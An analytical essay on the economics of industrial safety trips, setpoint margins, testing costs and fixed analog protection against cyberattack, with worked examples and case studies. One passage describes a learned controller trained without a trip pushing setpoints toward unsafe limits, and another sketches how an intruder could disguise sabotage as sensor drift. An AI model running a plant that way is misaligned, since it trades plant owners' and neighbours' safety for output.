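The change also lowers the trip's rating. In low demand, a probability of failure of 0.005 meets the numerical target for safety integrity level 2, which is between 0.001 and 0.01. In high demand, the target is based on dangerous failures per hour, and level 2 requires fewer than one per million hours. The trip's rate of one fault a century is slightly higher, so it meets only the level 1 target. More frequent testing would hardly help, because a technician would have to test the trip every few days to find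 a fault before the trip was next needed.

### The best distance from the trip

The owner pays for a wide margin in lost output and for a narrow one in trips. If P is the shadow price and C the cost of one trip, the yearly total is

cost = P × σ × k + C × N × exp(−k²/2)

The total is lowest where moving a little closer would add as much in trips as it earned in output. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

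P × σ = C × N × k × exp(−k²/2)

The left side, the value of one standard deviation, is $400,000 × 0.05 = $20,000 a year. If each trip costs $1 million, k is 5.84. The best setpoint is therefore 8.71 bar, which is 0.29 bar below the trip, and the pressure would reach the trip about once in 290 years.

The owner's 5σ setpoint was too close to the limit by this measure. At 8.75 bar the owner earns $17,000 a year more than at 8.71 but can expect to lose about $327,000 a year to trips. Staying too far from the limit costs much less, only about $20,000 a year at 7σ, so an owner who isn't sure of σ should leave a wider margin.

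With each setpoint at its own best distance, a better controller that halves σ is worth about $115,000 a year, a little more than the $100,000 it was worth at 5σ. A faster controller may also make the pressure cross its mean more often, but doubling that rate, N, would move the best distance only to 5.96σ and cost about $2,400 a year.

The cost of a trip matters more to the demand rate than to the setpoint:

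| Cost of one trip | Best distance | Setpoint (bar) | How often the trip acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 5.84σ | 8.71 | Once in 290 years |
| $100,000 | 5.42σ | 8.73 | Once in 27 years |
| $10,000 | 4.96σ | 8.75 | Once in 2.5 years |
| $1,000 | 4.44σ | 8.78 | 4.5 times a year |

At the best distance, the number of trips a year is Pσ/(Ck), so a trip that costs a tenth as much happens roughly ten times as often. An owner who makes restarts quicker and cheaper might not expect this. If the cost of a trip fell from $1 million to $100,000, an optimiser would raise the setpoint by 0.02 bar, earn about $8,000 a year from the extra pressure, and place more than ten times as many demands on the trip. The calculation includes the owner's cost of a shutdown but not the cost of the accident that follows if the trip fails.

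### What happens if someone deletes the trip

In this calculation, only the cost of a trip keeps the optimiser from raising the setpoint further. Without the trip or another penalty in its place, there is no best distance. Each 0.1 bar earns another $40,000 a year, so the optimiser raises the setpoint until it reaches a limit an engineer has programmed or the relief valve opens.

A learned controller could end up in the same position even with the trip still on the vessel. If the engineers trained it on a simulator that had no trip, a setpoint of 8.95 bar would have scored better than 8.71. On the real vessel, 8.95 bar is one standard deviation from the trip point, and the trip would stop the plant after about ten minutes.

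An owner might try to replace the trip with a price on the accident itself. Suppose the relief valve is also removed, and the owner enters a loss of $20 million each time the pressure passes 10 bar. Under the formula, the best distance is then 6.3σ and the setpoint is 9.68 bar, almost 1 bar above where the trip had kept it. Raising the loss to $1 billion lowers the setpoint by only 0.03 bar.

A loss 50 times as large makes so little difference because the tail of a normal distribution is extremely thin, so a small step back from the limit offsets the larger penalty. This result depends on the formula being right more than six standard deviations from the mean. The owner has no data in that range and, without the trip, would discover an error only by overpressuring the vessel.

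### Where the formula goes wrong

Suppose the vessel's fluctuations are three times their usual size for 0.1% of the year, or nearly nine hours, perhaps because a pump upstream is failing. The standard deviation over the whole year rises from 0.0500 to 0.0502 bar, too small a change to notice. But at the 8.71-bar setpoint, crossings rise from one in 290 years to about 13 a year. The crossings would come in clusters, and the first in each cluster would stop the plant, so the owner might see only a few trips a year. At $1 million each, those trips would still cost far more than the controller earns.

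An owner who knew about those nine hours, and treated each crossing as a separate trip, would choose a setpoint of about 8.37 bar. That is lower than the 8.5 bar the vessel ran at before the controller improved its operation, and worth $134,000 a year less than 8.71 bar. The old setpoint was also based on the normal distribution, so it may have been too high as well. It would cost less to detect the upset early and lower the setpoint only while the upset lasts, if the controller can do that reliably.

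Drift in the controller's transmitter has a similar effect. If the transmitter starts to read 0.05 bar low, the controller holds the true pressure 0.05 bar too high. The distance to the trip shrinks from 5.84σ to 4.84σ, and the trip acts once in 17 months instead of once in 290 years. The error is only half a percent of the vessel's design pressure, and a wider margin would have absorbed it. A plant that has narrowed its margin needs to calibrate more often to keep the benefit of running closer to the limit.

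The controller's model can also become less accurate. CISA warns that this happens when new data differ from the training data, as they can after a change to the production process. The agencies also note that rare, safety-related cases are hard to capture in industrial data. Moving the setpoint is enough to cause some of this problem, because it takes the controller into a range where it has little data.

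A rule in IEC's first edition limits how much anyone can rely on a figure like "once in 290 years". If an ordinary control system can cause a demand, the analyst must not assume a dangerous failure rate lower than one per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The rule predates learned controllers, but a controller that moves the feed or outlet valve appears to be part of the control system in IEC's sense. At that rate, the controller's own failures would account for about 96% of demands in the vessel's risk assessment, and pressure ripple for only 4%.

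The demand rate does not apply to an attack, because the attacker causes the demand deliberately. If an intruder in the controller drives the pressure up to the trip point, a demand is certain, and the chance of an accident is the trip's probability of failure, 0.005, regardless of the setpoint.

Trying again the next day adds little, because hidden faults persist and a trip that worked on Monday will probably work on Tuesday. An intruder who tried every day for the year between tests would have about a 1% chance of finding the trip broken. The intruder would do better to read the maintenance schedule and wait for a day when someone has bypassed the trip.

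An intruder who only wanted to cost the owner money could shift the pressure reading by 0.05 bar, which would look like drift. The plant would trip about every year and a half, and the engineers would probably blame the new controller. With the setpoint at 8.5 bar and the same σ of 0.05 bar, the intruder would need a shift of about 0.26 bar to cause trips as often, and that is much easier to spot.

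### How much credit a control system can have

Controllers can prevent demands as well as cause them. Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on a committee that works on the standard, gives the example of a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid as it flows through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and may burst. The trip puts out the flame, but purging the firebox and relighting the flame can take a long time. So some owners delay the trip and have the control system turn the flame down to a minimum first. If the flow returns before the trip, the heater doesn't have to shut down.

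Owners who install this want to count it as a layer of protection in their risk assessment. The 2003 first edition of IEC's *Functional safety* allowed an ordinary control system a risk reduction factor of less than 10. Marszal reads the second edition's limit as 10 or less, which means a probability of failure of at least 0.1. The amended second edition, *Functional safety* (2017), lists expanded requirements for this kind of layer among its main changes from 2003 and adds a security risk assessment.

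An owner can claim a risk reduction factor of at most ten for the layer. According to Kenexis, the layer must also be independent, documented, tested and secure against tampering. Marszal warns against crediting equipment whose failure caused the problem. If a broken flow sensor caused the low flow, for example, it won't recover in time to help turn the flame down. A second controller on standby doesn't count as redundancy.

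Strict independence would allow only one item in each accident scenario to pass through the control system. The committee thought this too restrictive and allowed two. In the heater, three items might pass through it: the flow loop whose failure starts the trouble, the alarm for hot tubes, and the reduction of the flame. The owner therefore has to leave either the alarm or the flame reduction out of the calculation. Suppose the flow loop fails once in ten years, and the alarm and the flame reduction each fail one time in ten. Counting both would give overheated tubes once in 1,000 years, without counting the trip, but under the rule the owner can claim only once in 100 years.

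For the pressure vessel, an engineer could program a limit that cuts back the feed at 8.9 bar. With one controller failure every 11 years and a trip failure probability of 0.005, an accident happens about once in 2,300 years. If the new limit is independent enough to qualify for the full credit of 10, that falls to once in 23,000 years. If it runs inside the learned controller and uses the same transmitter, it should get no credit against that controller's own failures. Under these rules, the owner can't justify removing the trip by pointing to the controller's accuracy in daily use, however high it becomes.

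### What the agencies say about AI and safety decisions

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 takes a similar position, but without calculations. It advises against letting large language models make safety decisions because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions in industrial plants on its own, and because it can hallucinate, producing false but plausible answers or data.

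The scope of that advice is unclear because its wording covers AI "such as LLMs". The concern about reliability applies to a small network that outputs a valve position as well as to a large language model, although hallucination is mainly a problem of the latter. Other warnings in the guidance also apply to both, such as that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical plants require. But the agencies define AI broadly enough to include some conventional safety systems with fixed logic, so they can't mean that no program should trip a plant. The most sensible reading is that a learned model may help to run the plant within limits that something else enforces, but shouldn't decide whether the plant is safe.

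CISA tells operators to identify the states in which an AI system can fail and to add these, along with steps for bypassing or replacing the system, to the plant's existing safety procedures. It also says people remain responsible for safety. Operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand, which they would need most just after the AI has failed. An owner who counts on operators to take over therefore has to keep them in practice.

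The agencies also want operators to compare an AI system's false alarms with how often real events occur. On the vessel, where a dangerous rise in pressure happens once in ten years, a learned detector that raised one false alarm a month would give about 120 false alarms for each real event. If the detector only warned operators, that rate might be tolerable, though they would soon learn to ignore the warnings. If it could trip the plant, the false alarms would cost $12 million a year.

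## What fixed protection costs to install, retrofit and maintain

An owner who runs a vessel closer to its limit may need a more reliable trip to keep the risk the same, and some plants have no hardwired trip at all. Buying one can look cheap. *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due* (Buntz, 2018) quotes Andy Bochman, a grid strategist at Idaho National Laboratory, as saying that some protections cost "very low dollars" and others nothing. One example is a vibration sensor wired to intervene when malware makes a machine destroy itself, as Stuxnet did with Iran's centrifuges.

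Bochman may well be right about the price of the sensor. But the owner also has to pay someone to design the circuit, may have to stop the plant to connect it, and has to test it for as long as the plant runs.

### The parts of the bill

Fixed protection has three one-time costs. The first is an engineer's design work, which includes choosing the protection's setting and checking it against the other layers. The second is buying the equipment and paying an electrician to install it. The third is lost production, if the plant has to stop for the installation.

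The other costs recur. Technicians run proof tests to check whether the device would still act, and the owner keeps spare parts. The plant may also lose an ability it had before, such as starting a pump from the control room.

To add the two kinds together, the owner can spread the one-off costs over the life of the device:

yearly cost = a × (design + equipment + outage) + testing + spares + functions given up

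a = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the return the owner could earn on the money elsewhere and n is the device's life in years. At 8% over 20 years, a is 0.102, so a one-time cost of $100,000 is equivalent to about $10,200 a year.

The table applies this to the hardwired trip on the 10-bar vessel. The prices are invented, and a special shutdown costs $1 million, the same as a trip in the earlier examples.

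| One-off cost | New plant | Running plant, during an overhaul | Running plant, special shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and review | $8,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Equipment and fitting | $12,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Lost production | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $40,000 | $1,040,000 |
| Spread over 20 years | $2,000 a year | $4,100 a year | $106,000 a year |

The pressure switch and relay are the same in all three columns. In a new plant, the vessel's maker adds one more connection for the switch, and an electrician already wiring the panel adds one more relay. In a running plant, an engineer first has to check what is installed, because the drawings may be out of date. Someone then has to empty the vessel before cutting into it, and find room for the cable. Waiting for the next overhaul avoids most of the extra cost, but the vessel may run for several years without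 the trip.

*Cyber-Informed Engineering Case Study of an Integrated Hydrogen Generation Plant* (Eggers, Le Blanc and colleagues, 2021) argues for making such changes early. The plant would use heat and electricity from a nuclear reactor to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The first flow diagram had no valves or instruments. A team added them, then spent a week asking what would happen if the flow or temperature in each part went higher or lower than intended. They found, for example, that opening a new bypass valve could cause an unplanned change in the reactor's power.

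The team recommended separating the two plants' controls, so that the hydrogen plant's demand for heat could not change the flow of steam from the reactor. At that stage the change affected only a drawing, but in a finished plant engineers would have had to rewire and retest working controls.

Early design still costs money. A week's work by eight people at $100 an hour would cost $32,000, which is more than the whole trip costs in the new plant above. Only a large project can spread that cost over many protective functions. Separate controls would also prevent an optimiser at the hydrogen plant from automatically drawing more steam when hydrogen was selling well.

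### What testing costs

Testing can easily cost more than the device. Testing less often saves money but gives a hidden fault longer to go unnoticed. If c is the cost of one test and T the number of years between tests, then

yearly cost = c/T + D × (λT/2) × L

D is the number of demands a year, λ is the rate of hidden faults, and L is the loss if the trip fails. The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

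T = √(2c / (DλL))

On average, the vessel's protection has to act once in ten years and develops a hidden fault once in a century. As before, an accident costs $20 million, and the calculation leaves out the relief valve. If a test costs $1,000 in technicians' time, the best interval between tests is just under four months.

But a test can stop the plant by mistake. If one test in 100 does so, and each stoppage costs $1 million, the expected cost of each test rises by $10,000 and the best interval between tests rises to about a year. Testing then costs the owner an average of about $10,500 a year, five times the yearly cost of the trip in a new plant. If every test required a special shutdown, the best interval would be ten years, and the trip's probability of failure on demand would rise from 0.005 to 0.05.

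An owner can save money by paying for a trip that is easy to test. If three pressure switches and relays are wired for two-out-of-three voting, a technician can test one switch while the other two hold the feed valve open. The valve itself still needs a test, which may have to wait for an overhaul.

Testing a trip more often doesn't reduce the time it is out of service because of testers' mistakes. Suppose a technician forgets to remove a bypass after one test in 100, and nobody notices until the next test. The trip is then out of service 1% of the time, however often it is tested. With yearly tests, its probability of failure on demand rises from 0.005 to 0.015.

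### A utility that replaced relays with software

*Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Enterprise Risk Management* (Ohrt, Wright and colleagues, 2024), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a fictional utility that provides water and treats sewage for about 500,000 people. The law requires the utility to review its risks at least every five years. In this review, it looks for the damage an attacker could do through its control systems.

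The utility's pumps and treatment plants can run indefinitely without automation. But experienced staff have left, and the utility isn't sure its current staff can run them by hand. It writes new procedures and trains operators to run, stop and restart facilities manually. It also buys backup communications equipment for its most remote sites. Operators then try running the most critical facilities without automation. The training exercises continue on a regular schedule, so they add to yearly costs.

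Staff generally agree that many of the utility's assets have engineered controls, but nobody has kept the documents up to date. A detailed review finds that several newer well pumps lack a hardwired delay relay, which makes the motor wait before restarting. When a deep-well pump stops, water falling back down the pipe can spin it backwards. Restarting the motor too soon can then shear the impeller, the part that pushes the water, off its shaft. On the newer pumps, the designers had instead used a timer in the PLC's software, which an intruder could defeat. The utility retrofits relays at those wells.

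Ohrt and colleagues give no prices, but the software timer could have cost more than it saved. Suppose a relay costs $300 to add while an electrician is building the pump's panel, and $1,500 to add later, including travel, new drawings and a test. At ten wells, the software would have saved $3,000 and the retrofit would have cost $15,000. Finding out which wells lacked relays may have cost more than the retrofit itself. The utility loses little production, because it can stop one well for a few hours while others supply the water.

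The utility's next measure is a hardwired relay at each well site, where pumps add treatment chemicals to the water. The relay blocks remote commands to start or stop the chemical pump, so an attacker can't use them to add too much or too little, but the utility's own operators can't use them either.

The cost of staff time depends on what controls the relay. If someone has to visit each of 30 sites twice a month to start or stop a pump, and each visit takes an hour at $60, the utility spends $43,200 a year. The 30 relays themselves cost $45,000 at $1,500 each, or about $4,600 a year spread over 20 years. But if the relay starts the chemical pump whenever the well pump runs, staff need to visit only when something unusual happens, and the running cost could be very small.

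Either way, the relay controls only whether the pump runs. If software still sets the pump's speed, an intruder could change the dose by changing the speed. To prevent this, the utility would have to fix the speed or limit it physically, and a learned controller could then no longer adjust the dose as the water changed.

The utility also wires a float switch to its sewage pumps, because the level transmitters there are unreliable and a pump that runs dry can be damaged. The switch would be useful even if nobody ever attacked the utility, so its whole cost should not be counted as security spending. The remaining measures, which are cheaper or less physical, include a reliable connection to a neighbouring water system, offline copies of the PLC programs, and prepared statements for customers.

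Staff score seven kinds of harm on a five-point scale, treat an attack as nearly certain, and judge that these changes would reduce the harm to an acceptable level. The method also recommends a project if its benefit-cost ratio, the present value of benefits divided by that of costs, is above one. But a lower harm score has no dollar value, so the utility decides to go ahead without a figure showing whether the relays are worth their cost.

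### A bigger flare or a faster shutdown

In refineries and chemical plants, protection can cost millions of dollars because the gas released by relief valves has to go somewhere. Many valves discharge into a shared pipe that leads to a flare, a tall stack that burns the gas. Engineers size the pipe and the flare for the worst event that could open many valves at once, such as a power failure that stops all the cooling pumps.

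The alternative is a high-integrity pressure protection system. It detects rising pressure and shuts off the source before the relief valve opens, usually with three voting sensors and fast valves. If the system is reliable enough and local rules allow it, engineers can leave the protected vessel's gas out of the flare load calculation.

Take a site with four distillation columns, each of which would release 100 tonnes of gas an hour in a power failure. Its flare can handle 400. The owner wants to add a fifth column of the same size. These prices are again invented:

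| | Larger flare | Pressure protection on the new column |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost | $12 million | $1.5 million |
| Spread over 20 years | $1,222,000 a year | $153,000 a year |
| Inspection and testing | $20,000 a year | $60,000 a year |
| Total | $1,242,000 a year | $213,000 a year |

The protection system saves about $1 million a year, even though it costs three times as much to test. It may also avoid a long outage. Every running unit on the site needs the flare, so a larger pipe usually can't be connected until the whole site stops.

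If the power fails once in ten years and the protection system fails one time in 1,000, the flare receives too much gas once in 10,000 years. But if an intruder disabled the system, all five columns would release gas in the next power failure, and the flow would be 125% of what the flare can handle. The pressure lost along a pipe rises roughly with the square of the flow, so it would be about 56% higher than the engineers had planned for. That extra pressure would push back on all the relief valves and could reduce the flow through them, so an attack on one column's protection could endanger the other four.

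The owner can avoid this without buying the larger flare. Pressure switches and relays can close the new column's steam valve without software. Like the voting relays described earlier, they need more frequent testing. Even if testing cost three times as much, at $180,000 a year, the total would be $333,000 a year, about $900,000 less than the flare. But this version would have to be just as reliable against ordinary faults, and it has more parts that can fail than a relief valve with an open path to a flare.

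### Stopping a turbine that spins too fast

If a generator suddenly loses its connection to the grid, its steam turbine speeds up, because the steam keeps driving it after the electrical load has gone. If the steam valves don't close within seconds, the rotor can break apart.

The traditional trip is a bolt inside the shaft, held in by a spring. The outward force on the bolt rises with the square of the speed. At about 110% of normal speed, the force overcomes the spring and the bolt moves out far enough to strike a lever, which releases the oil pressure that holds the steam valves open. An electronic trip uses three sensors to count the teeth of a wheel on the shaft as they pass, and closes the valves when at least two of the sensors show that the shaft is turning too fast.

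The main difference in cost comes from testing. To find the speed at which the bolt acts, operators have to disconnect the generator and deliberately run the turbine too fast. At 110% of normal speed, the stress from rotation is 21% higher. If the bolt sticks, operators have to stop the turbine some other way. On some turbines, operators can use oil to move the bolt at normal speed, which shows that it isn't stuck but not that it would act at the right speed. With an electronic trip, a technician can feed a false speed signal into one channel at a time while the turbine keeps running.

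Suppose a test of the bolt takes a 100-megawatt turbine out of service for six hours, and each megawatt-hour would have earned $20 after fuel. The lost generation costs $12,000, and fuel and staff for the test cost another $5,000. If one test in 10,000 wrecks a $50 million turbine, that risk adds $5,000, bringing the expected cost of each test to $22,000. An electronic trip might cost $150,000 to fit, or $15,300 a year over 20 years, plus $2,000 a year for tests.

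| Arrangement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Existing bolt, tested every year | $22,000 |
| Electronic trip only | $17,300 |
| Electronic trip, with the bolt kept and tested every three years | $24,600 |

With these invented figures, the electronic trip is cheaper, which gives the owner a sound reason to choose it. But many electronic trips run software. Eggers and colleagues list high-consequence events that a digital system could cause at a reactor, including a digital turbine control failing to trip on overspeed when the mechanical trip is disabled.

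Keeping the bolt as a backup costs $7,300 a year. If the bolt develops a hidden fault once a century, testing it every three years leaves a 1.5% chance that it fails when needed. If an intruder disabled the electronic trip, the bolt would therefore still have a 98.5% chance of working. Keeping it also leaves the owner with a second device that can stop the turbine by mistake. Removing it would be hard to reverse, because putting a bolt into a shaft that wasn't built for one would be far more expensive than leaving an old one in place.

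### Cheap relays that few utilities wanted

Owners reject protection for reasons besides price. In March 2007, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by disconnecting it from the grid and quickly reconnecting it out of step. The grid forced the rotor back into step, which damaged 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and destroyed the coupling to the generator, according to Control Global's *18 years later* (2025). Engineers call this attack Aurora. It can also damage motors and transformers, including those of a utility's customers.

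Two manufacturers sold relays that could detect the problem and disconnect the equipment before the grid's force reached it. Joe Weiss, a control-system security consultant, put the price below $1,000 each in Control Global's *A major cyber threat to critical infrastructures is from ... the electric utilities* (2013). Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, which Weiss co-wrote, puts it at less than a few thousand dollars. It estimates that a small utility with 20 substations would need 10 to 80 relays, and a large one with 12,000 would need 1,000 to 24,000 relays.

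At $3,000 per relay, the small utility would pay at most $240,000 and the large one $72 million, excluding design, installation and testing. Power Magazine compares the price with the cost of downtime for a large industrial customer, which can exceed $1 million a day, and with months of waiting for new equipment. But the utility would pay for the relays, while the customer would bear most of the cost of downtime.

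The US Defense Department, whose bases depend on commercial power, funded projects at utilities willing to try the relays. Only two utilities were installing them in 2013. If free or subsidised hardware attracted so few, something other than the purchase price must have deterred the others.

One reason was the fear of spurious trips. The utility Dominion commissioned a study from the consultancy Quanta, which concluded that the relays would cause them. Weiss calls the study's assumptions dubious. A large utility had grounds for concern even if each relay was very reliable, because 24,000 relays that each tripped by mistake once a century would cause 240 needless trips a year.

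In the field trial, the first utility had supplied several dozen reports of grid disturbances, and the relay sent no false trip signals, according to Weiss (2014), in *Aurora mitigation status and lack of industry credible response*. That is encouraging but limited evidence. If there were 36 reports, zero false trips would still be consistent with a true rate as high as one in 12 disturbances. The trial also didn't include close calls, because none of the disturbances combined the two conditions the relay needs to trip.

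Regulation may have mattered more. In June 2007 NERC advised utilities to classify digital devices that could cause this kind of damage as critical cyber assets, which would bring extra security work, paperwork and audits. Weiss suspects that utilities feared a substation would fall under these rules once they fitted the relay, though he calls this conjecture. But in Control Global's *Why has Aurora become so political*, he says the advice applied to substations without the relay, in which case fitting one should have reduced the burden. The confusion could have discouraged utilities from fitting the relay.

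Compliance could easily cost more than the hardware. For the small utility, $240,000 of relays comes to about $24,000 a year over 20 years. If the rules added $20,000 of compliance work a year at each of its 20 substations, the utility would pay another $400,000 a year.

Some utilities also doubted that the 2007 test was realistic, and none of them had to act. In a 2013 congressional report from Senator Markey's office, 91% of the investor-owned utilities that answered said they complied with mandatory measures against Stuxnet, but only 21% said they had adopted the voluntary ones. The survey didn't measure use of the Aurora relays, but it suggests that many utilities did little more than the rules required. Weiss wrote in 2025 that industry interest in Aurora had remained low.

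Weiss and his co-authors all worked on the relay project or for the utilities in it, so they had an interest in its success. Treating these relays as hardwired protection is also a problem, because they are programmable. In 2016 a security company, Mission Secure, took control of one of the two models and removed its ability to trip, Control Global reports. A utility that bought 24,000 of the relays to close one gap would also have had 24,000 more computers to protect.

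### When the law requires a look at safer designs

In February 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signed a rule requiring some plants to analyse safer technologies and chemicals. Refineries and chemical plants with processes in the strictest tier of the agency's chemical accident programme also had to assess whether the safer options were practicable, and in some cases had to install them.

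The agency announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, and in February 2026 it proposed to drop the requirement for existing refineries and chemical plants, including the practicability assessments and the duty to install anything, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. The analysis would remain only for new processes in the strictest tier, as Williams Mullen's *EPA's Proposal to Change Clean Air Act Risk Management Program Rule* explains.

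PolicyRisk's *EPA Pushes Common Sense for Chemical Risk Prevention* (2026) reports that the agency estimates cutting back this analysis would save firms more than any other part of the proposal. Firms would not have spent all of that money on protective devices, because they can also comply by switching to a less dangerous chemical. But the ranking fits the examples above, where the largest costs come from changing a plant that is already running.

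Limiting the analysis to new processes makes economic sense for the same reason, but it offers little benefit to people who live near existing plants, many of which will run for decades. An owner can sometimes improve an old plant cheaply during an overhaul, but may not look for the chance without the analysis.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) justifies the change partly by the lack of specific data showing that the current standards reduce accidental releases or would do so. However, firms could hardly have shown fewer accidents from many of the 2024 requirements, because the deadlines for meeting them had not yet arrived, as Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) points out.

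Data on the worst accidents would be scarce in any case. If 1,000 plants each had a severe accident once in 2,000 years, about five would occur in a decade. A measure that halved the risk would reduce that to two or three, and a regulator couldn't distinguish that drop from chance.

The public comment period has closed, and Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* forecasts a final rule later in 2026. Sidley expects lawsuits over it, as there were over the earlier versions. A company deciding now whether to pay for an analysis therefore has a reason to wait.

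### Analog backups for a whole grid

In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 80,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored it within hours by manually resetting circuit breakers. *In the Age of Cybercrime, the Best Insurance May Be Analog* (2016), a Bloomberg Businessweek article, cited the attack in discussing whether other grids should keep backups that don't depend on computers. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, recommended physical backup hardware for the most vulnerable parts of the power grid and other key infrastructure.

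Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University who had worked for the Pentagon's research agency, objected that analog safety backups across the national grid would be "prohibitively expensive". According to the article, however, owners would install them only in mission-critical systems. Michael Assante of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, said that in 95% of applications, digitizing and connecting equipment brings more benefit than not doing so.

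Fisher and Danzig don't really disagree, because she was pricing backups for the whole grid and he had asked for them only in the most vulnerable places. As a rough comparison, fitting all 24,000 Aurora relays at the large utility would cost $72 million for protection against a single kind of attack, while fitting 5% of them would cost $3.6 million.

However, Assante's 95% wasn't a count of devices, and the most important sites may also be the most expensive to shut down for the work. Identifying those sites takes the kind of study that Idaho National Laboratory recommends, and the owner has to repeat it as the grid changes. If the study misses a critical function, the money spent on other functions won't protect it.

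For some analog equipment, lost flexibility would be a bigger drawback than price. The article describes a proposed controller whose instructions change only when a person inserts a new circuit board. Assante conceded that such controllers would be more expensive and less adaptable than a PLC. They would suit a limit that rarely needs to change, but a learned controller that engineers retrain every few months could not run on one.

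The cheapest analog backup is often one the owner already has. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents US utilities, has described the industry's plans for running the grid without its digital systems. Kauffman reports in *The ‘MacGyver Project’* that keeping manual equipment, such as the pistol-grip handles that operators turn, is central to these plans. When a utility replaces an old control panel, leaving the handles in place may add little to the cost, but the utility still has to pay for people who know how to use them and can reach the substation.

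## Weighing a certain cost against an attack of unknown likelihood

An owner can work out fairly closely what a float switch or a lower setpoint costs. Nobody can be as confident about the chance of an attack that the switch would stop. People who want to keep fixed protection anyway usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. A capable attacker who wants to get into a plant's control system will eventually succeed.
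2. Some of the things the attacker could then do are intolerable.
3. A fixed device makes those things impossible.
4. The owner can bear the cost of the device.

If all of this is true, the owner should keep the device. But each premise can be disputed, and nobody can judge whether a cost is acceptable without some idea of the benefit.

### Getting in

Andy Bochman, the Idaho National Laboratory strategist who said that some protections cost almost nothing, writes in *Internet Insecurity* that critical digital systems with any connection to the internet "can never be made fully safe", whatever their owners spend. *Countering Cyber Sabotage*, a book on CCE, makes the narrower claim that current defences can't stop well-resourced attackers who have chosen a particular target.

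The best objection is that an attacker needs more than access to a plant's computers. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, say industrial systems are difficult to attack because they have distinct structures and proprietary communication protocols. An intruder who reaches a PLC still has to learn which valve it moves and what would happen if the valve closed.

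Cary and Cebul also expected that machine learning might make such attacks easier. Steffenson argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that AI now gives many more people abilities that once took a state months of work. His main evidence is that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Such discoveries make it easier to break into a plant's systems, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker could work out how to burst a particular vessel.

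The premise is therefore a reasonable warning against relying on software alone. But it doesn't give the chance that someone will try to wreck a particular plant in a given year, which an owner needs to calculate an expected loss.

### Which outcomes are intolerable

Owners already accept small chances of terrible accidents. *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Bridges and Mohandas, 2026) compares limits that companies might set on how often each accident scenario may kill one person, from once in 1,000 years to once in 100,000 years. It uses $10 million as a sample value for a death in the United States. Safety engineers judge whether a risk is tolerable by both the harm and how often it happens, so calling an outcome intolerable without mentioning its frequency is incomplete.

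An average means little to an owner who can't survive the loss. A company worth $150 million can't spread the cost of a $200 million accident over 1,000 years, because the first one would bankrupt it. Bochman told Buntz that CCE starts with the parts of an operation that can't be allowed to fail for any reason. Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security* reproduces a similar test for a whole country, proposed by Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary. He would not let cyber weaknesses reach the point where they would probably stop the United States from making or carrying out a decision fundamental to its security.

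Bridges and Mohandas also don't allow an owner to use a cost calculation to justify an intolerable risk, break the law or ignore relevant good practice. For the more serious of the remaining risks, they multiply the benefit of a safeguard by a "disproportion factor", such as 2, so the owner has to spend more than the strict expected loss.

So the premise holds for few outcomes. At a large company, a $2 million overflow that injures nobody is probably not one of them, and in that case the float switch has to be worth its price, like any other purchase.

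### What a fixed device can remove

In Walsh's interview *Danzig*, Danzig himself says that a committed attacker with a lot of resources can eventually get around analog equipment. He expects it to stop weaker attackers, and to make a strong one work harder and perhaps become easier to notice. An analog gauge can also show operators what is really happening, so that an intruder who controls the plant doesn't also control everything the operators see.

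A fixed device can protect against an intruder who might defeat a second computer. Geer's Hoover Institution essay, *A Rubicon*, points out that spare copies protect against random faults but give a thinking opponent the same weakness to exploit in each copy. If two identical PLCs can each stop a pump, an intruder who knows how to disable one can disable the other in the same way. If the owner replaces the second PLC with a float switch that fails 1% of the time, an intruder who disables the remaining PLC has only a 1% chance of causing an overflow.

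More accurately, a fixed device makes one outcome very unlikely, rather than impossible, when the attacker can use only software. That claim is still strong enough to use in a calculation.

### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the yearly chance of an event at which the expected loss avoided equals the yearly cost of protection:

break-even probability = yearly cost / loss avoided

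In one invented case, a float switch prevents a tank from overflowing. In another, a reactor's owner gives up some throughput to stay below a hardwired trip.

| Protection | Yearly cost | Loss avoided | Break-even probability | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Float switch | $3,000 | $2 million | 0.15% a year | Once in 667 years |
| Reactor trip | $200,000 | $200 million | 0.1% a year | Once in 1,000 years |

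The trip costs 67 times as much as the float switch, but it is justified at a slightly lower probability of attack. A manager who looked only at the costs would probably question the trip first.

The relevant probability is the chance that, in a given year, something would cause the loss without the device and the device would prevent it. For an attack to cause the loss, someone has to choose the plant, get in, work out how to do the damage and defeat the other layers of protection. If an attacker who chose the tank had a one-in-ten chance of completing the remaining steps, the float switch would pay for itself only if the chance of being chosen was above 1.5% a year. If half of the successful attackers would also disable the switch by tying down the float, that threshold would double to 3%.

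Such a threshold is useful even when nobody knows the true probability, because the owner only has to decide whether the probability is above or below it. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a successful attack on the tank at 0.5% a year and another puts it at 5%. Both estimates are above the threshold, so the owner should buy the float switch whichever engineer is right.

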